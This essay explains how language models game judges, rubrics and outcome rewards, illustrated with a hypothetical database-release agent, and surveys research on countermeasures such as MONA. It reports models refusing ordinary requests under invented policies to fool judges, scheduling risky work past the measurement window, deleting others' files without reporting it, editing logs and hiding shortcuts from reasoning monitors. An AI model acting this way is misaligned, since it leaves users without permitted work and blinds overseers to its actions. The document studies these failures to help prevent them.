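Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The judge may have more knowledge than the model in training, or more time to check an answer. Researchers usually test such judges by measuring how closely they agree with a trusted source on a fixed set of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when other models are then trained to score well with those judges.

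The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used these judges to train other models with GRPO, and used gpt-oss-120b to assess the results. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

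| Judge used for training | Agreement with the large model | Large model's scores for the models trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Same, with a written rubric for each task | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion weights, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4 billion weights, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | Became very high |

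The judge with the lowest agreement produced the highest scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicts how a judge will perform in training, which keeps pushing the model toward answers the judge overrates.

The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that they were bad too. The best-scoring Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, citing an invented policy that banned what the user wanted. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and a note praising the refusal. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large model's instructions to warn it about the trick, but it still worked. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. The 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 89.6% for creative writing on that benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

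The smaller judges probably learned the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first if both can be fooled in the same way. A person who read ten of these answers would have noticed the problem immediately.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides a judgement into smaller questions. For each prompt, somebody writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge model decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For the release agent, naming the largest affected table might count for 3 points, reporting similar past incidents for 3, explaining how to undo the change for 2 and justifying the decision for 2. A report that meets everything except the second criterion earns 7/10.

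The rubric can contain knowledge that the model in training lacks, such as a doctor's list of symptoms to ask about, but the judge must apply it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked whether the responses met the newly credited criteria. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

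Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted on-topic content that didn't meet the criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. The leading models preferred the responses of the model trained with the stronger judge to those of the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics in this study never deducted points, which may have encouraged the model to add claims. A release agent trained on the rubric above could likewise learn to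 write thorough reports without making better decisions.

Researchers have proposed fixes at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria as the model's errors become apparent, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues measure how closely the model's usual responses resemble those it writes when given the rubric. With the weak judge, this resemblance stopped increasing midway through training, about when real quality peaked, while the reward kept rising.

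### A model's agreement with itself

A model can judge its own answers, which requires no labels but adds no facts about the task. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for assigning high probability to its own words.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that all these methods make a model more confident in the answers it already prefers. This helps when the preferred answer is usually right. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 60% of its attempts and its mistakes vary, training on the majority answer can raise that figure towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the model stop giving the right one.

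In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the methods differed only in how soon this happened. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar failures during long training in every model it tested except one specialised in mathematics. That model remained stable only when majority voting supplied the reward, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

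In the worst cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem while its reward keeps rising. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this to how problems interact in training. A change to the model that helps with one problem is reinforced only by that problem, but a general bias towards a particular answer is reinforced by all of them. The release agent releases about 80% of changes of a certain kind, so "release" wins the vote in about 94% of groups of eight rollouts. Training would reinforce the general habit of releasing along with any reasons specific to the change. The agent could end up releasing everything, and its reward would not fall if this caused outages.

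The same study found that collapse gets worse with larger training sets. This fits a result from He, Zuo and colleagues, who trained without collapse on small, specialised sets of problems, even when the majority answer to every problem was wrong at the start. They suggest using the method for brief training on the problems a model is about to solve.

They also tested rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Performance kept improving in these early experiments, without the usual collapse, because the check supplied information that the model's confidence did not. The release agent could check its seven-minute estimate by running the migration on a full copy of the table, but it has no similar check for the decision itself.

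## How models game the outcomes they are rewarded for

An outage log records only whether an outage happened. An agent can't flatter the log as it might flatter a judge, but it can avoid outages in ways that the company would never accept. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. This can happen even when every recorded outcome is correct, because the company doesn't measure everything it cares about.

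### Passing the check without doing the task

The company counts outages within seven days of a release. Suppose a change has a 30% risk of causing an outage, so releasing it is worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average and the agent should hold it. But the agent could schedule the heaviest part of the migration for the eighth night. If this cuts the risk in the first seven days to 5%, releasing is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. The agent now gets more reward on average by releasing the change than by holding it, even though the migration is as dangerous as before.

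Training can reinforce this trick only after the agent has tried it, perhaps by accident. GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, so it reinforces the trick most strongly on tasks where honest attempts fail.

NIST, the US standards institute, reports that agents passed a bug-fixing test by looking up newer code that already contained the fix. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from metadata. According to a summary by the technology company Noqta, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9% of the time. Both models come from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero's later training was all reinforcement learning, while V3's included supervised fine-tuning. The difference suggests that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, but supervised fine-tuning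 may also have discouraged them in V3.

Shortcuts can also spread between agents without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. A release agent that reads earlier reports could therefore pick up the eighth-night trick from a single example.

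### Good results by unacceptable means

A migration is less likely to fail if nothing else is using the database. An agent with enough access could cancel the monthly payroll run and then complete the migration safely. There would be no outage, that week or later, but the company's staff wouldn't get paid. The reward wouldn't reflect the missed payroll because nobody thought to include it.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

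The UK's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (The Next Web) reports that all five leading models in one set of cybersecurity tests cheated by this standard. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Such behaviour has also caused harm outside tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

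### Making the prediction come true

An agent that earns rewards for its forecasts can also do better by making events easier to predict. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts whatever the risk, but it doesn't reward keeping the risk low. An honest forecast's expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is 0.16 when the risk of an outage is 20%, and a perfect 0 when an outage is impossible or certain. Causing an outage therefore improves the score as much as preventing one, and is usually easier. An agent could start the migration at the busiest hour of payday, forecast an outage with 99% confidence and get a nearly perfect score. The release agent's penalty of 4 for an outage would far outweigh this gain, but an agent rewarded only for its forecasts has no such penalty.

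A forecast alone may change the result. Suppose when a forecaster states a 20% risk, the payments team carries on as usual and 20% of releases fail. When it states 95%, the team moves payments to a neglected backup system, which fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.0475. Training rewards lower scores, so it favours the 95% forecast even though that forecast leads to more failures.

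An agent could also influence the resolver, which decides what happened. If the release agent can edit the incident log, it can relabel an outage as planned maintenance and still receive the reward for a quiet week.

Most of the forecasting studies described earlier train on past events, which no forecast can change. *FutureWorld* used future events, but a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas doesn't affect the weather. Gaming becomes a serious problem when a company trains a forecaster on decisions that its staff make after reading the forecasts, because the forecaster can then be rewarded for influencing those decisions. The company could reduce the problem by withholding some forecasts from the staff and training only on those, provided the forecaster has no other way to affect the decisions.

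### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary all count as cheating.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
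|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in the table mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Evidently, an agent can be capable without cheating often. But the tracker compares finished products, so it can't show which part of their training caused the difference.

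A low cheating rate on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a close predecessor of the tracker's best model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because some cheating escapes detection.

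Learning to cheat on one task may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

### Rewarding the process instead

Rewarding outcomes can teach a model the wrong lesson, so a developer could instead reward good steps and ignore the result. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They wrote that outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect for policy decisions and for forecasts that span decades. They also argued that rewarding outcomes is unsafe, because as systems get better at raising a score, they will eventually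 do so by "compromising sensors, corrupting institutions" or other bad actions, if that is easier than doing the work.

People already trust many things because of how they were made. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. An engineer could likewise reward the release agent for a relevant search or a careful estimate. The agent would then get no reward for moving the heaviest work to the eighth night unless the engineer saw a good reason for it.

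Training can also combine process and outcomes. For an AI business adviser, the essay suggests learning from choices that look good to a human supervisor in advance, then using predicted long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good. For the release agent, engineers could rule out cancelling the payroll run and use the outage record to help decide the closer question of whether to release or hold.

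The essay concedes that training directly on outcomes almost always does better on any single measure, and that this approach replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language. One reader replied that companies would therefore face strong pressure to return to training on outcomes. Another comment suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome.

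A more basic problem is that overseers can approve only what they understand. The agent's seven-minute estimate assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and engineers who share that assumption would approve the estimate every time. Overseers can also reject good ideas. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder. A reward based on their approval would have discouraged the move, which turned out to be one of the best of the match.

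### How MONA limits planning

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept this limit in exchange for safety. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent reward hacks that need at least two steps. The eighth-night trick is such a hack, because the agent first writes the schedule and later releases the change.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

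r(sᵢ, a) + E[rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step, here without a discount. The schedule earns nothing when the agent writes it, but it gets credit for making the later release worth 0.75. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

r(sᵢ, a) + approval(sᵢ, a)

After the agent takes a step, such as writing the schedule, an overseer rates how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what follows. Training reinforces each step according to its immediate reward and this rating. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's predictions of which steps will help later.

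The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick for MONA to prevent it. An engineer who sees no benefit in waiting until the eighth night gives the schedule no extra approval, and the reward for the quiet week isn't credited to that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current step, so MONA doesn't stop it from persuading the overseer. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as relabelling an outage in the log.

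Researchers tested the MONA training method in three settings designed to make cheating possible. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Over ten training runs per method, MONA earned a lower measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

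In the second setting, the same model decided on loan applications in which nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its wording, but MONA didn't. In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to earn its reward by moving one block. The ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera that kept count and score twice, while the MONA agent scored once.

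Noisy approval still worked well, but multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on observed outcomes. The process rewards described earlier can have the same problem. Math-Shepherd, for instance, labels single steps, but it bases each label on how the continuations from that step end. If the continuations succeed by exploiting a delayed migration, the step that set up the delay scores well. To get MONA's protection, a developer needs ratings from a person or model that judges the step without seeing the results.

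An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They gave this advice before the attack on Hugging Face. Their experiments also had built-in opportunities to cheat, and the two with language models lasted only two steps, so they don't show how much performance an agent that works for a hundred turns would lose with MONA.

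### Penalties on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning often reveals a hack. If the release agent writes that an outage on the eighth night won't count, the company may be tempted to penalise that sentence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too.

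Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26% too, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

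This was one small run, and not part of any production model's training. But in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was excluded from the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. If a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5, then a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5 and one it hides earns 1. The model therefore gains more by hiding the shortcut than by giving it up.

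Penalties on actions can have the same effect if the monitor misses some hacks. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining the update from each detected hack to a separate set of weights, which the developer removes after training. In experiments limited to small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

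A process reward for the release agent should therefore depend on what the agent did, such as running the migration on a full copy of the table, not on how innocent its reasoning sounds. If the company doesn't score the reasoning, engineers who read it have a better chance of learning why a migration was due to run on the eighth night.
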